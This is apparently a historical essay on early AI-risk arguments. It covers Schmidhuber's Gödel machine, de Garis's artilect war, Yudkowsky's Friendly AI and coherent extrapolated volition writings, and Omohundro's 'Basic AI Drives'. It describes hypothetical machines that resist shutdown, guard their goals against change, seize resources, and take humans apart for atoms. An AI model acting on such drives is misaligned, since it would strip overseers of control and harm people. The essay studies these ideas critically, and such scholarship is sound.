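A machine that turns the Earth into computers to prove a theorem is dangerous because it sticks to its goal. In 2003, five years before Omohundro's paper on AI drives, Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist in Lugano, Switzerland, worked out mathematically what a machine that rewrites its own program would do with its goal. He wanted people to build the machine and wasn't looking for dangers.

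In his diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning, or on learning how to learn* (1987), Jürgen Schmidhuber began from genetic programming, in which a computer makes random changes to a set of programs and keeps those that work best. A program makes these changes, so he applied the method to that program too, and then to the program that changes it. He recalls in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* (2020) that he drew a robot that bootstraps itself for the thesis cover.

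Thirty years later, in slides on the Future of Life Institute's website, Schmidhuber (2017) credited Good with "informal remarks" on the intelligence explosion and himself with "concrete algorithms" from 1987, 1993, 1994 and 2003. The contrast is fair as far as the mathematics goes, but Good also raised the possibility that the machines would exterminate people, which the algorithms do not address.

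### A perfect agent that nobody can build

In April 2000, Marcus Hutter described the agent now called AIXI in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. He had a Munich address at the time. He then developed the theory at IDSIA, an AI institute in Lugano, on a Swiss research grant that Schmidhuber held.

AIXI combines Solomonoff's theory of prediction with decision theory. At each step the agent considers every computer program that could have generated its observations so far. It gives shorter programs more weight, so a program ten bits shorter than another counts about a thousand times as much. It then works out which sequence of actions would bring the most reward on average across these programs, and takes the first action in that sequence.

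No computer can carry out the calculation AIXI requires, and in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) Hutter calls AIXI more a definition than an algorithm. He also designed a version that considers only programs up to a fixed length, but even a limit of 100 bits leaves about 10³⁰ programs to run at every step.

AIXI by itself has little bearing on the risk arguments. It never rewrites its own program. The theory also covers only environments that a computer could simulate, and AIXI isn't computable, so none of those environments can contain AIXI. Like a real chess program, it has no representation of being unplugged.

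### How a Gödel machine rewrites itself

The Gödel machine can change every part of its own software. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that arithmetic can encode statements about itself.

The machine starts with an ordinary program for its task, which need not be a good one. Beside it runs a proof searcher, which works from a list of axioms. These describe the hardware, the initial software, whatever people know about the environment, and the utility function *u*, which scores outcomes. The proof searcher runs many short programs that write proofs, and these can also propose a rewrite, meaning code that may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher. The machine runs a rewrite only after it has found a proof of this statement:

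*u*(switch to the rewrite at time *t*) > *u*(keep the present software and go on searching)

Here *u* is an expected value, as in Omohundro's chess example. The time *t* lies slightly in the future because checking the proof takes time, and if the machine can't finish the check before *t*, it does nothing.

The right-hand side includes every better rewrite the searcher might find later, so an improvement doesn't qualify if a much better one is likely to turn up soon. The left-hand side includes everything the new software will do, including its own later rewrites. Schmidhuber concludes that, if the machine's axioms are consistent, any rewrite it makes is the best available given those axioms and its utility function.

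The guarantee is strong, but it doesn't make the machine fast. The searcher divides its time among proof-writing programs according to their probability, which is lower for longer programs. Suppose, for illustration, that programs are written in a language of ten instructions and the one needed is 20 instructions long. Its probability is 1 in 10²⁰, so the machine needs about 10²⁰ steps to run the program's first step, which takes about 3,000 years at a billion steps a second. Schmidhuber points out that an early rewrite might speed up the searcher, but the machine has to find that rewrite first.

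A Gödel machine also has to ignore any improvement it can't prove, however large. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, so more computing power would not remove this limit. The machine could therefore stop improving while better designs still existed, which makes it weak evidence for the runaway self-improvement that Good described.

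### Why the machine keeps its goal

The design allows the machine to rewrite its utility function. The protection comes from the test, which uses the machine's current utility function.

Suppose the chess machine from Omohundro's talk is a Gödel machine whose utility is the number of chess games it expects to win, currently 1,000. One rewrite doubles the speed of its proof searcher and raises that number to 1,010. Another replaces the utility function with one that gives a million points for every move at checkers. After this second rewrite, the machine would score very highly by the new function but win no chess games. To make this change, it would have to prove that 0 is greater than 1,000, which it can't do if its axioms are true. It can prove that the first rewrite is an improvement, and because that proof covers all later changes, the first rewrite can't lead to the second.

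In his list of frequently asked questions, Schmidhuber considers whether a self-improving machine could adopt a "bogus" utility function that promises big rewards. He answers that it couldn't, because its present utility function would have to approve the change. The machine might still change its goal if doing so served the old one. For example, a machine that valued chess might agree to care a little about checkers too if its owner credibly offered 2,000 extra games of chess in return.

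Omohundro argued in 2008 that nearly any rational agent would protect its goals. Schmidhuber's result covers only one design, and only the changes that the machine makes to itself. It doesn't show that a machine that won't change its own goal would stop others from changing it. That would follow only if the machine's axioms described its owner and his plans well enough for it to prove that resisting him would serve its current goal, and Schmidhuber doesn't make that argument.

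Schmidhuber does describe a machine that acquires resources. If it expects to run for 100 years, he writes, it might spend ten of them building faster hardware out of materials in its environment. Assuming that it gets no reward while it builds, the new hardware has to raise its yearly reward by a little over 11% to increase the total. The same reasoning applies to any goal that benefits from more computing, which brings it close to instrumental convergence. Schmidhuber doesn't discuss whether anyone else might need the materials.

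Two of his other examples support the later argument less than they seem to. A robot searches for gasoline to stay alive, but its reward is proportional to how long it lives, so survival is its goal and not a means. In the other, the most rewarding thing a machine can do is press a lever forever, and it may delete most of its own software to press faster. This machine is an exception to convergence because it gains by making itself less intelligent.

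The theorem holds for any utility function that can be written formally. This is close to assuming the orthogonality thesis, because the machine is an equally good optimizer whatever goal its builders give it. It therefore protects a badly chosen goal as well as a good one. Schmidhuber drew no warning from this and wrote, "We believe that Gödel machines should be built." He argued that later changes would not be destructive because each had to be useful according to the current utility function, a condition that Minsky's Riemann machine would meet even while taking the planet apart.

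Shane Legg, a New Zealander at IDSIA, did warn of the dangers. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a formal measure of machine intelligence, which adds up the reward an agent can expect in every computable environment and gives simpler environments more weight. It measures how well an agent gets rewards, whatever the rewards are for, so it separates ability from aim much as Bostrom's definition did five years later. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that Hutter supervised at the University of Lugano, ends with the dangers. Legg thought that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power and that people should prepare carefully for one. The university accepted the thesis in June 2008, three months after Omohundro's talk in Memphis, so Legg's warning was not the first. He kept to the subject as a researcher at University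 College London. Upcoming's *Machine Super Intelligence*, a notice for a talk he gave in that role, lists as its last topic whether building such a machine is a good idea.

### De Garis and the artilect

Hugo de Garis had been asking that question since the 1980s. He was born in Sydney in 1947 and, according to a 1999 notice from the Krasnow Institute in Virginia, took his doctorate in Brussels in 1991 and then worked in Japan. He calls a machine vastly more intelligent than people an artilect, short for "artificial intellect". In *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989), de Garis predicted that the question of which species should dominate the planet would dominate twenty-first-century politics, and called for a world conference. The article appeared in *AI Magazine*, the journal of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, then based in Menlo Park, in Silicon Valley.

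He gave the fuller argument in *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), published in the Belgian journal *Revue Internationale de Philosophie*. He wrote it in May 1989, almost certainly in Brussels, before he moved to Japan. The Kyoto address on his own web copy is from a later job.

De Garis compares AI researchers to the physicists of the 1930s who split the atom without thinking much about nuclear war. He writes that an atomic bomb at least has the advantage of being "totally stupid" and under human control, whereas an artilect would go through an intelligence explosion until it saw people as we see mice.

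De Garis probably didn't think of the intelligence explosion independently. His paper's keywords include "Ultra Intelligent Machine", which is Good's term "ultraintelligent machine" written as three words. He doesn't cite Good, but he cites a chapter of *Machines Who Think*, the book for which Fredkin gave McCorduck his warning.

De Garis's account of what goes wrong is more original. A machine can judge a change to one of its parts by how well it serves the rest of the design, but it can't judge changes to the topmost parts this way, because there is nothing above them to serve. De Garis thought the only test left might be survival, as in evolution. The machine would make random changes to itself and keep whatever lasted. After enough of these changes, its "moral circuits" might no longer produce any sympathy for people, and when materials ran short it might remove whichever inferior species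 consumed the most.

Schmidhuber's design answers the question of 1990, because the machine can use its old goal to judge a new one. The two men therefore disagree about whether goals stay fixed as a machine improves itself, as in the Gödel machine, or drift, as in the artilect. A machine with a fixed goal is dangerous only if its builders chose the goal badly, but if goals drift, choosing the first ones well does not make the machine safe. De Garis's picture fits a machine that people improve by trial and error better than it fits a capable planner, which would have reason to avoid random changes to its goals if it could foresee the drift.

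De Garis dismisses the hope that artilects would obey us, but he does so by definition, since he doesn't count an obedient machine as an artilect. He accepts that people could build intelligent machines that stay obedient, and doesn't show that those machines would be much less capable.

### A war over whether to build them

In the 1990 article, de Garis also made an argument that none of the other early writers made. He expected people to split into "Cosmists", who would want to build artilects, and "Terras", who would want to stop them, and he expected the two sides to fight. In 2008 he presented the best-known version of this argument, *The Artilect War*, at the conference in Memphis where Omohundro talked about the chess robot. By then he was directing a four-year, three-million-yuan project to build an artificial brain at Xiamen University in China, and he called the Terras "Terrans".

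De Garis first estimates what an artilect could do. Using the same kind of multiplication as Kurzweil, he estimates that the brain processes 10¹⁶ bits a second. He expected computers to store one bit on each atom by about 2020. A handheld device would then process some 10⁴⁰ bits a second, and one the size of an asteroid 10⁵², or 10³⁶ times as many as a brain. The forecast for 2020 failed, but his prediction of war requires only that people see the machines catching up.

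In de Garis's scenario, household robots get smarter every year, and people start to ask whether to set a limit. Terrans fear that artilects will come to see humans as pests and wipe them out. They would rather kill a few million Cosmists than risk billions of lives, and they strike before the artilects exist because afterwards they would lose. The Cosmists have expected the attack and armed themselves. De Garis takes the death tolls of major wars, from one million in the Napoleonic Wars to between 50 and 100 million in the Second World War, and extrapolates to billions of deaths late in this century.

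De Garis's graph is poor evidence because it fits a curve through only three wars, and the death toll it predicts also undermines the Terrans' motive for war. In a hypothetical world of eight billion people, a first strike that kills five million saves lives on average if the chance that artilects would otherwise exterminate everyone is above about one in 1,600. If the strike starts a war that kills three billion, the chance has to be above 37.5%. Terrans who believed the graph would therefore need to be far surer of the danger than Terrans who expected a quick victory. De Garis could reply that people often start wars expecting to win quickly, or that the Terrans would also count the future generations lost to extinction.

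In de Garis's war, humans do the killing, and they may do it before anyone has built an artilect. The war could happen even if superintelligence were impossible, provided that enough people believed it was possible and feared it. The arguments of Good, Omohundro and Bostrom, by contrast, concern what the machines themselves would do. A worldwide ban would remove that danger for as long as it held, but an attempt to impose one might start de Garis's war. In 1990 de Garis had hoped for a skeleton world government that could enforce a moratorium, and in the 2008 paper the Terrans begin by seizing the world government in a coup.

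He was of two minds about which side was right. After his talks he asked audiences to vote on whether to build artilects, and they usually split about evenly. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* he says that he is both a Cosmist and a Terran, but that losing humanity would be a smaller tragedy than never building an artilect, which would be worth a trillion trillion trillion human beings. He seems to be measuring worth by processing speed, since that number, 10³⁶, is also his ratio for an asteroid-sized machine. Moravec was also willing to see machines replace us, but for a gentler reason, that they would carry on our culture.

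De Garis wrote a book-length version of *The Artilect War* in 2001, while he was a professor at Utah State University. Angus & Robertson's *The Artilect War* (2005), a bookseller's record, lists the publisher as ETC Publications in the United States, and bibliographies usually place the firm in Palm Springs, California. The book's publisher was therefore probably Californian, but its author was not, and the argument had already been in print in Belgium for fifteen years.

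### Who took up these ideas

Schmidhuber's work reached the English-language AGI circle early. He thanks Goertzel and Solomonoff for comments on the Gödel machine, and he contributed a chapter on it to *Artificial General Intelligence*, which Goertzel co-edited. This does not show that Omohundro took the idea of goal preservation from him. Omohundro argued from the economics of rational choice and needed no proof searcher, so he could easily have reached the same conclusion alone.

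Schmidhuber, in turn, probably developed his ideas about self-improvement independently of Good and Vinge. The expanded Gödel machine paper cites neither of them among its 63 references. He seems to have come to the subject through learning algorithms and mathematical logic and connected it with Good later, although a missing citation doesn't prove that he hadn't heard of Good.

AIXI had a clearer influence, but on later technical research. Leike's 2016 thesis, written at Hutter's university in Canberra, develops Hutter's theory. Legg was the most influential of the group, as a co-founder of DeepMind, the London company that Google bought in 2014.

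De Garis was known early for summarizing fears about machines. *Just Another Artifact*, a 1998 paper on the website of the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, discusses why people expect machines to conquer the world. It cites his 1990 article as a summary of such fears in scientific writing, a few lines after a lecture by Vinge. The citation concerns machines turning on people, which others had already written about. His argument about war between humans over AI reached an academic collection in de Garis and Halioris (2009), *The Artilect Debate*, but it never became part of the standard case. The five-step chain that Swoboda and colleagues give includes no war between humans.

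His reputation may be part of the reason. Goertzel's profile *Hugo de Garis* calls him a "Visionary Pessimist" and reports that a fellow researcher had asked whether he was truly insane. His vocabulary may have lasted better than his argument. De Garis had been using the word "Cosmist" in print since 1990, and Goertzel, whose Cosmism is the "C" in TESCREAL, knew him. But Goertzel could equally have taken the name from the older Russian movement.

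## Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings from 1996 to 2008

Eliezer Yudkowsky did more than anyone else to bring the four arguments together, but like Moravec and de Garis, he at first wanted people to build the machines. He was born in September 1979, grew up in Chicago, left school after the eighth grade and then taught himself. None of his early texts lists a university affiliation, and most had no publisher. He put them on his own web pages and announced them on mailing lists.

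In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (September 1998), Yudkowsky told the mailing list of the Extropians, an early transhumanist group, how he became interested in the singularity. He had grown up with *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, a popular book about scientists who hoped to defeat death and copy minds into computers. Then, in a collection of Vinge's stories from the library, he read that history would reach a kind of singularity, after which the world would be beyond our understanding. He thought that Vinge was right and that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life.

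Within months Yudkowsky had written "Staring into the Singularity", which he announced at 17 in *Sites* (1996), a message to the same list dated 18 November. The essay's theme was that beings smarter than people would be utterly incomprehensible to us. It also offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. A companion page stated Algernon's Law, his name for the claim that any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage. The law raises the question of which features of the human mind are there only because natural selection put them there, and he later asked the same question about machine minds.

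### Why he wanted to hurry

At first Yudkowsky was sure that superhuman minds, which he called Powers, would be ethical, and that they would therefore keep him alive and make him one of them. By September 1998 he still expected them to be ethical but was no longer sure that this would save anybody. He wrote that they might take people apart "for spare atoms" because it was efficient, even if people were no threat to them. He asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died giving birth to something greater.

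He also wrote that these possibilities hardly affected his commitment, whether their probability was 0% or 90%. In essays on the blog Overcoming Bias in the autumn of 2008, he reconstructed his earlier reasoning. He had thought that if there was a right thing to do, a superintelligence would find it more reliably than people could. He had also thought that if nothing was right, no choice was better than any other, so there was no reason to hold back.

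Suppose the probability that there is a right thing to do is *p*, and that building the machine is worth *V* if there is one. If there isn't, everything is worth zero. The expected value of building the machine is then *p × V*, which is positive however small *p* is. This calculation leaves out the case in which some things matter a great deal to people and not at all to the machine. If that case has probability *q* and the loss would be *L*, the expected value is *p × V − q × L*. With the invented figures *p* = 0.5, *V* = 100, *q* = 0.2 and *L* = 1,000, the expected value is 50 without that case and −150 with it.

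Yudkowsky concluded in 2008 that he had confused what is right with what every intelligent mind would find convincing. Under the orthogonality thesis, an intelligent mind need not be convinced by what is right.

### An institute to speed AI up

In 1998 Yudkowsky also published the first version of "Coding a Transhuman AI", a design for a self-improving machine. In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), his notes on life after the Singularity, he calls it a "200K-tome", meaning 200 kilobytes of text. *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) proposed an institution to bring about the Singularity and a scheme for starting an AI industry, which he later said might be unnecessary.

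According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky posted the plan to three mailing lists on 1 January 2000. On 27 July he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, based in the Atlanta area, with Brian and Sabine Atkins. He had met Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, on the Extropians' list.

Accounts of the institute's original purpose differ. MIRI, as it is now called, says that the founders wanted to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its tax filings for those years state the purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, and in June 2001 Yudkowsky wrote that its founders had believed Friendly AI was the best technological challenge to confront first. MIRI's version is probably closer to the truth, because it is awkward for an organisation that now wants AI development to stop, and because Yudkowsky began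 his long treatment of safety only after the founding. In *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001), he reminded the Extropians that in September 2000 he had taken some time off from "Coding a Transhuman AI" to write a "small subpaper". Eight months later the subpaper was 740 kilobytes long, more than twice the length of everything else in the design.

### The change of mind

MIRI dates Yudkowsky's change of view to between 2000 and 2003. In essays from 2008, he describes it as slow and reluctant. He still expected a superintelligence to work out the right morality for itself, but as a precaution he began asking what programmers would have to do if it didn't. Working on the answer made the possibility seem more real, and he changed his mind little by little without telling himself that he had been wrong.

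He called the last step his "naturalistic awakening". He stopped picturing an AI as a kind of person and began to think of it as an optimization process, something that steers the world towards certain outcomes. Natural selection is another example, and it produced eyes and wings without understanding or caring about anything. Such a process would not look for the right morality unless someone had designed it to.

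Yudkowsky wrote these recollections five years or more after the events, using his old mistakes to teach others how to reason. The texts of the time support them fairly well. In *Creating Friendly AI*, released in June 2001, in the middle of the change, he argues that programmers must design a machine to care about people. But he is still confident that a well-designed machine could correct its makers' moral errors, even if all of them were wrong about the right action.

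### What "Creating Friendly AI" already contains

The book-length text assumes the most abrupt kind of intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky compares this to designing a bridge for ten times the expected traffic. As a safety margin, he argues, the designers of a Friendly AI should assume that it might go from roughly human ability to superintelligence in weeks or hours, and that there is no room for errors they can't undo. He adds that he also thinks this speed is the most likely one.

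Yudkowsky's argument about motives starts with an example in which somebody punches an AI in the nose. A human would hit back without thinking, because evolution gave humans that reflex. A young AI might conclude only that it should not stand there next time. If it understood that the attacker meant to punch it, it might ask whether it should punch itself in the nose every so often, or ask the attacker to stop wanting this. To decide to hit back, it would have to understand that people are less likely to attack someone they expect to retaliate. Yudkowsky argues that the human reflex depends on many parts that must fit together, so it would not appear in a program by itself.

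Yudkowsky says the same about selfishness. Human goals centre on the person who has them because natural selection worked mainly on individuals. An AI that cared nothing for itself would never have had selfish temptations to overcome. This removes the usual reason for expecting a robot rebellion, but it doesn't make the AI safe. He imagines an AI whose only goal is to keep traffic moving. It might run over pedestrians to increase speeds, without any malice, because nobody had told it that this was bad.

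The argument works best for a mind that programmers write by hand. In a footnote, Yudkowsky allows that a fairly stupid AI might pick up the idea of punching back from human literature, but he treats this as a minor complication. Today's language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they can acquire humanlike behaviour without evolving it. Yudkowsky was right that humanlike motives need a cause, but he underestimated human writing as a possible one.

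Yudkowsky states instrumental convergence in general form in three pages on "convergent subgoals". The most obvious of these subgoals, he writes, is becoming more effective. Survival follows indirectly, since the machine wants the future to contain a capable agent with its goals, and the simplest way to ensure that is to continue to exist. An equally capable machine with the same goals would do just as well, even if it came from the star Aldebaran.

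He also names two exceptions. A machine whose goal is to end its own existence won't try to survive, and a machine that can achieve its goal once and for all has no further use for itself afterwards. Bostrom's machine that keeps counting its 32 paperclips is a good counterexample to the second.

Yudkowsky's list includes two subgoals that designers should prevent. One is preserving the present goal, which would stop the machine from learning better ones. The other is turning all the matter in the solar system, including human bodies, into computers. He notes that the gain from using human bodies might be extremely small. Even a small gain is reason enough to use them if nothing in the machine's goals gives weight to what is already there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved much the same thing for their simple model fifteen years later.

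The general idea, and not only the Riemann example, was therefore available online by June 2001, from an institute in Georgia, and the text already used the word "convergent". Omohundro's later version adds an economic argument, and Omohundro was more alarmed. Yudkowsky wrote that convergent subgoals "are not a killer problem for Friendly AI", because a subgoal can't override the final goal it serves. A machine that truly cares about people won't dismantle them to get a faster processor. This is correct, but it makes safety depend entirely on the final goal. In 2001 he thought that giving a machine nothing but a theorem to prove would take "sheer gibbering stupidity", and that smaller mistakes in the laboratory would give plenty of warning.

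Yudkowsky also proposed a design meant to stop a machine from keeping a bad goal. The machine treats its goal as a description of something it doesn't fully know, and what its programmers say as evidence about that thing. If a plan has a 90% chance of satisfying the current description, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, the plan has an 81% chance of being what was wanted. If the machine can't tell whether the programmers want X or Y, it would choose correctly half the time on its own and 90% of the time after asking them. It therefore has a reason to ask, and to keep the programmers able to answer. The AI researcher Stuart Russell has since based his own proposals on a similar uncertainty.

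The design relies on honest programmers. If the machine decides there is a 0.2% chance that its makers are too self-deceived to be trusted, it cannot be more than 99.8% certain of anything they tell it, including that they are trustworthy. If it catches them in a deliberate lie about something basic, it may have to doubt nearly everything they taught it.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems from Silicon Valley, argued in *Wired* in April 2000 that people should give up some dangerous technologies altogether. Yudkowsky, who was in Georgia, opposed a ban and wanted development to continue. He answered that anyone who thought the world could turn away from computing should first get it to give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses. Like Vinge, he argued that a ban would give an advantage to countries that ignored it.

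### Coherent extrapolated volition

By 2004 Yudkowsky was far less confident. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) describes wiping out the human species as an easier problem than building a Friendly AI. An AI whose goal is to have people press a reward button may fill the solar system with ever larger records of reward. One that has learned to make humans smile may fill it with tiny smiley faces. His list of ways to destroy humanity includes a machine that improves itself by proof and keeps its goal fixed, built by people who don't know how to choose the goal. The description fits Schmidhuber's Gödel machine.

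"Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004) is mainly about what goal to give an AI. Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so handing Fred box A would do what he said without helping him. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts.

He then extends this to everyone. A Friendly AI should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It should act where those wishes agree. The strength and clarity of wishes count as well as the number of people who hold them, so a strong, settled preference of 10% of people might outweigh a minor, confused one of 60%. For example, if each person's preference had a weight of 0.9 in the first group and 0.1 in the second, the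 totals for every 100 people would be 9 and 6.

Yudkowsky uses three terms for what can go wrong with such a prediction. Spread is how unpredictable a person's future wishes are, muddle is how far they contradict each other, and distance is how hard it would be to explain them to the person now. The greater these are, the less the AI should do. It should also be much more willing to prevent things than to promote them. His example is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves will set a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He says this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to predict, the young AI should call a programmer or shut itself down.

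Critics usually first ask Yudkowsky who gave him the right to decide for everyone. In 2001 he had answered "Absolutely nobody!", and the 2004 proposal is a serious attempt to keep the programmers' values from determining the outcome. It doesn't fully succeed, because the AI is supposed to predict our wishes using the method we would prefer, but it needs an initial method to find out which one that is, and the programmers have to supply it. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two other problems, that human values may not converge and that the procedure would be very difficult to carry out. Yudkowsky soon considered the essay out of date because he had confused a method for starting the AI with a description of a pleasant future.

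### Californian links before the move

MIRI's reissues of the 2001 and 2004 texts both give San Francisco as the place of publication, which is an anachronism. The institute was in Georgia until 2 February 2005, when, according to Timelines, it moved to the Bay Area. Anyone who copies the citation will wrongly place two of the most important early texts in California.

Yudkowsky's early writings had modest links to California. The Extropy Institute, which ran the Extropians mailing list, was Californian. Its co-founder Max More came from England to study philosophy in Los Angeles and ran the institute from that area for most of the 1990s, before moving to Texas. The Extropians' mixture of free markets and faith in technology is close to the one Barbrook and Cameron described. But anyone with an email address could join the list, and Yudkowsky wrote to it from the Midwest and then from Georgia.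 Through it he found readers, critics and a co-founder for the Singularity Institute. He sent the April 2001 draft of "Friendly AI" to what he called "the community" for comment before its official launch, which was the closest it came to peer review.

The Foresight Institute, Drexler's nanotechnology organisation in Palo Alto, was a second link, this one to Silicon Valley. Yudkowsky rushed out a new version of "Coding a Transhuman AI" for a Foresight gathering in May 2000, almost certainly held in Palo Alto. *Creating Friendly AI* later opened with a sentence of praise from Drexler and another from Goertzel. In 2003 Yudkowsky gave a talk called "Foundations of Order" at another Foresight gathering, according to *Singularity Institute* (2011), a copy of an encyclopedia article. The Singularity Institute also sent a speaker that year to a transhumanist conference at Yale, in Connecticut.

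Critics seldom mention that some of the Californian influence came from academic psychology. The claim that human motives are products of evolution, and that a machine won't have them by default, depends on evolutionary psychology. Yudkowsky recommends *The Adapted Mind* (1992) on the subject. Two of its three editors, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, worked at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and the third, Jerome Barkow, worked in Canada. Yudkowsky also recommends the English science writer Matt Ridley and the Australian novelist Greg Egan.

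The claim that the arguments descend from transhumanism is stronger for Yudkowsky than for Good. Yudkowsky took the idea of the Singularity from Vinge and his early hopes from a book about transhumanists, and he found his first audience among the Extropians. The transhumanists mostly gave him optimism, which rested on the assumption that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. He reached his warnings by giving up that assumption while he was living in Georgia.

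### Two chapters for Oxford

After the move, Yudkowsky wrote two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom and the Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković edited for Oxford University Press. Timelines dates the writing to 2005, and the book came out in 2008. It gave him editors and a publisher from outside his own circle, which he had mostly lacked before.

One chapter is about biases that make people misjudge large risks. It describes an experiment in which researchers asked people how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Yudkowsky argues that if people's concern doesn't grow with the number of birds, their feelings are a poor guide to the difference between a disaster and human extinction.

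The other chapter, Yudkowsky (2006), *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, is the first of his major texts on AI risk with a Californian address. The surviving draft has a Palo Alto address and is dated 31 August 2006. He begins by saying that the greatest danger of AI is that people decide too early that they understand it.

They do so, he argues, because every mind they have met is human, and all human minds are built to nearly the same plan. He argues from genetics that complicated machinery can evolve only if almost everyone already has nearly all of its parts. If an adaptation needs ten genes, and half the population has each one, only one person in 1,024 will have all ten, so natural selection can hardly favour the adaptation as a whole. People therefore differ only in small ways, and they stop noticing what they share.

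Yudkowsky then asks the reader to imagine a map of all possible minds, where humans occupy a tiny circle in one corner and an AI could be anywhere else. He had already written about "minds in general" in *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), an article on Kurzweil's website, so this idea also predates the move.

Yudkowsky illustrates the mistake with an example from biology. Some biologists once expected animals to limit their own breeding for the good of the group, which is how a kind person might solve overcrowding. In the 1970s, the biologist Michael Wade selected groups of flour beetles for small populations. The populations shrank, but they did so because the beetles evolved to eat more of each other's eggs and larvae, a solution no decent person would have considered.

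Yudkowsky also warns against arguing from what an AI could do to what it will do. A superintelligence could bake cheesecakes a mile high, but to conclude that the future will be full of them, someone must also show that it would want to bake them. This counts against careless predictions of doom as much as against careless optimism. His own reason for expecting harm is instrumental convergence. The AI neither hates people nor loves them, he writes, but they are made of atoms that it could use for something else. He had used the image of the atoms in 1998, when he thought the Powers might have good moral reasons for taking us apart, but by 2006 his argument no longer required the AI to have a moral reason.

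Finally, Yudkowsky argued that an AI could seem to leap suddenly in intelligence even if it had improved steadily. The village idiot and Einstein are very close together in the range of possible minds, although people think of them as the two ends of the scale. An AI could spend years below the village idiot's level, then pass Einstein very soon after reaching it.

An AI's self-improvement might also accelerate. Yudkowsky compares it to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. Whether the reaction grew depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled about every 1,155 generations of neutrons, or every two minutes, until he shut it down. If *k* had been 0.9994, one neutron would have led to about 1,670 in all, counting itself, before the reaction died out. Building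 the reactor took years, but once it was running, its speed depended on the neutrons and not on how fast the physicists worked. In the same way, decades of slow progress in AI research are little evidence of how fast a machine would improve if each improvement led on average to slightly more than one other.

The comparison shows how much can depend on a small difference in *k*, but not whether *k* is above or below one in AI research. It is also flawed, because in a reactor *k* stays nearly the same from one generation of neutrons to the next unless someone moves the control rods. But in research, *k* would fall as the machine improved if Thorstad is right about diminishing returns.

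## Steve Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives"

Of the four arguments, instrumental convergence has the strongest claim to a Bay Area origin. Yudkowsky had already listed convergent subgoals in "Creating Friendly AI", but Steve Omohundro made the full case, with an economic argument for why machines of very different designs would behave alike. In 2007 he was running Self-Aware Systems, a company trying to build self-improving software, and the byline of his paper reads "Self-Aware Systems, Palo Alto, California".

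### From San Francisco to Memphis

"The Basic AI Drives" was formally published and presented outside California. IOS Press in Amsterdam published it in February 2008, in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence. Omohundro gave his talk in Memphis on 3 March, at a workshop on the social and ethical implications of AI that followed the conference.

By then he had been making the argument around the Bay Area for six months. On 9 September 2007 he spoke at the Singularity Summit, which the Singularity Institute held in San Francisco's Palace of Fine Arts. Attendance was about 1,000 according to *The Singularity Summit 2007* (Omohundro, 2007), and 600 or so according to *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007), a report in the magazine *Reason*. Six weeks later Omohundro gave a colloquium at Stanford. On 4 November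 he asked people at a Foresight Institute weekend to design the world of 2030, assuming that self-improving AI and advanced nanotechnology both existed (Omohundro, 2007, *Foresight Vision Talk*).

The dates on Omohundro's website need some care. The post with "The Basic AI Drives" is dated 30 November 2007, but it mentions a revision of 25 January 2008 and the February publication, so he must have edited it later. The longer paper behind it, Omohundro (2007), *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, went online on 5 October, but the surviving version is from January 2008. The transcripts are firmer evidence. Self-Aware Systems (2007) posted the San Francisco one on 29 October. In it, Omohundro already describes a chess program that resists being shut off and argues that such machines would protect their goals and seek resources.

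Omohundro could easily have met the idea before, since he sat on the Singularity Institute's advisory board and the institute had published Yudkowsky's pages on convergent subgoals six years earlier. In San Francisco, however, he mentions Yudkowsky only for quoting Good, and he takes his theory from economics. The earliest known text with the general idea comes from Georgia, but it was Omohundro's version, from Palo Alto, that made the idea famous.

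### The conference in Memphis

Ben Goertzel, Pei Wang and Stan Franklin edited the volume that contains Omohundro's paper, and the University of Memphis, where Franklin taught, hosted the meeting. The editors wanted a forum for a subject that most AI researchers had set aside. The preface to *Artificial General Intelligence*, an earlier book that Goertzel co-edited, distinguishes AGI from "narrow AI", meaning programs for specific tasks such as playing chess. Omohundro's chess-playing robot has a narrow goal but general intelligence.

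The conference met next in Arlington, Virginia, then in Lugano, Mountain View and Oxford, so only one of the first five meetings was in the Bay Area. It has stayed small compared with the main AI conferences. Omohundro's audience at the workshop there already took general AI seriously, so publication is weak evidence that sceptics had examined the argument. In Memphis he thanked only Carl Shulman by name for comments on the paper. EA Forum's *Basic AI drive* lists a 2010 paper on the drives that Shulman wrote for the Singularity Institute.

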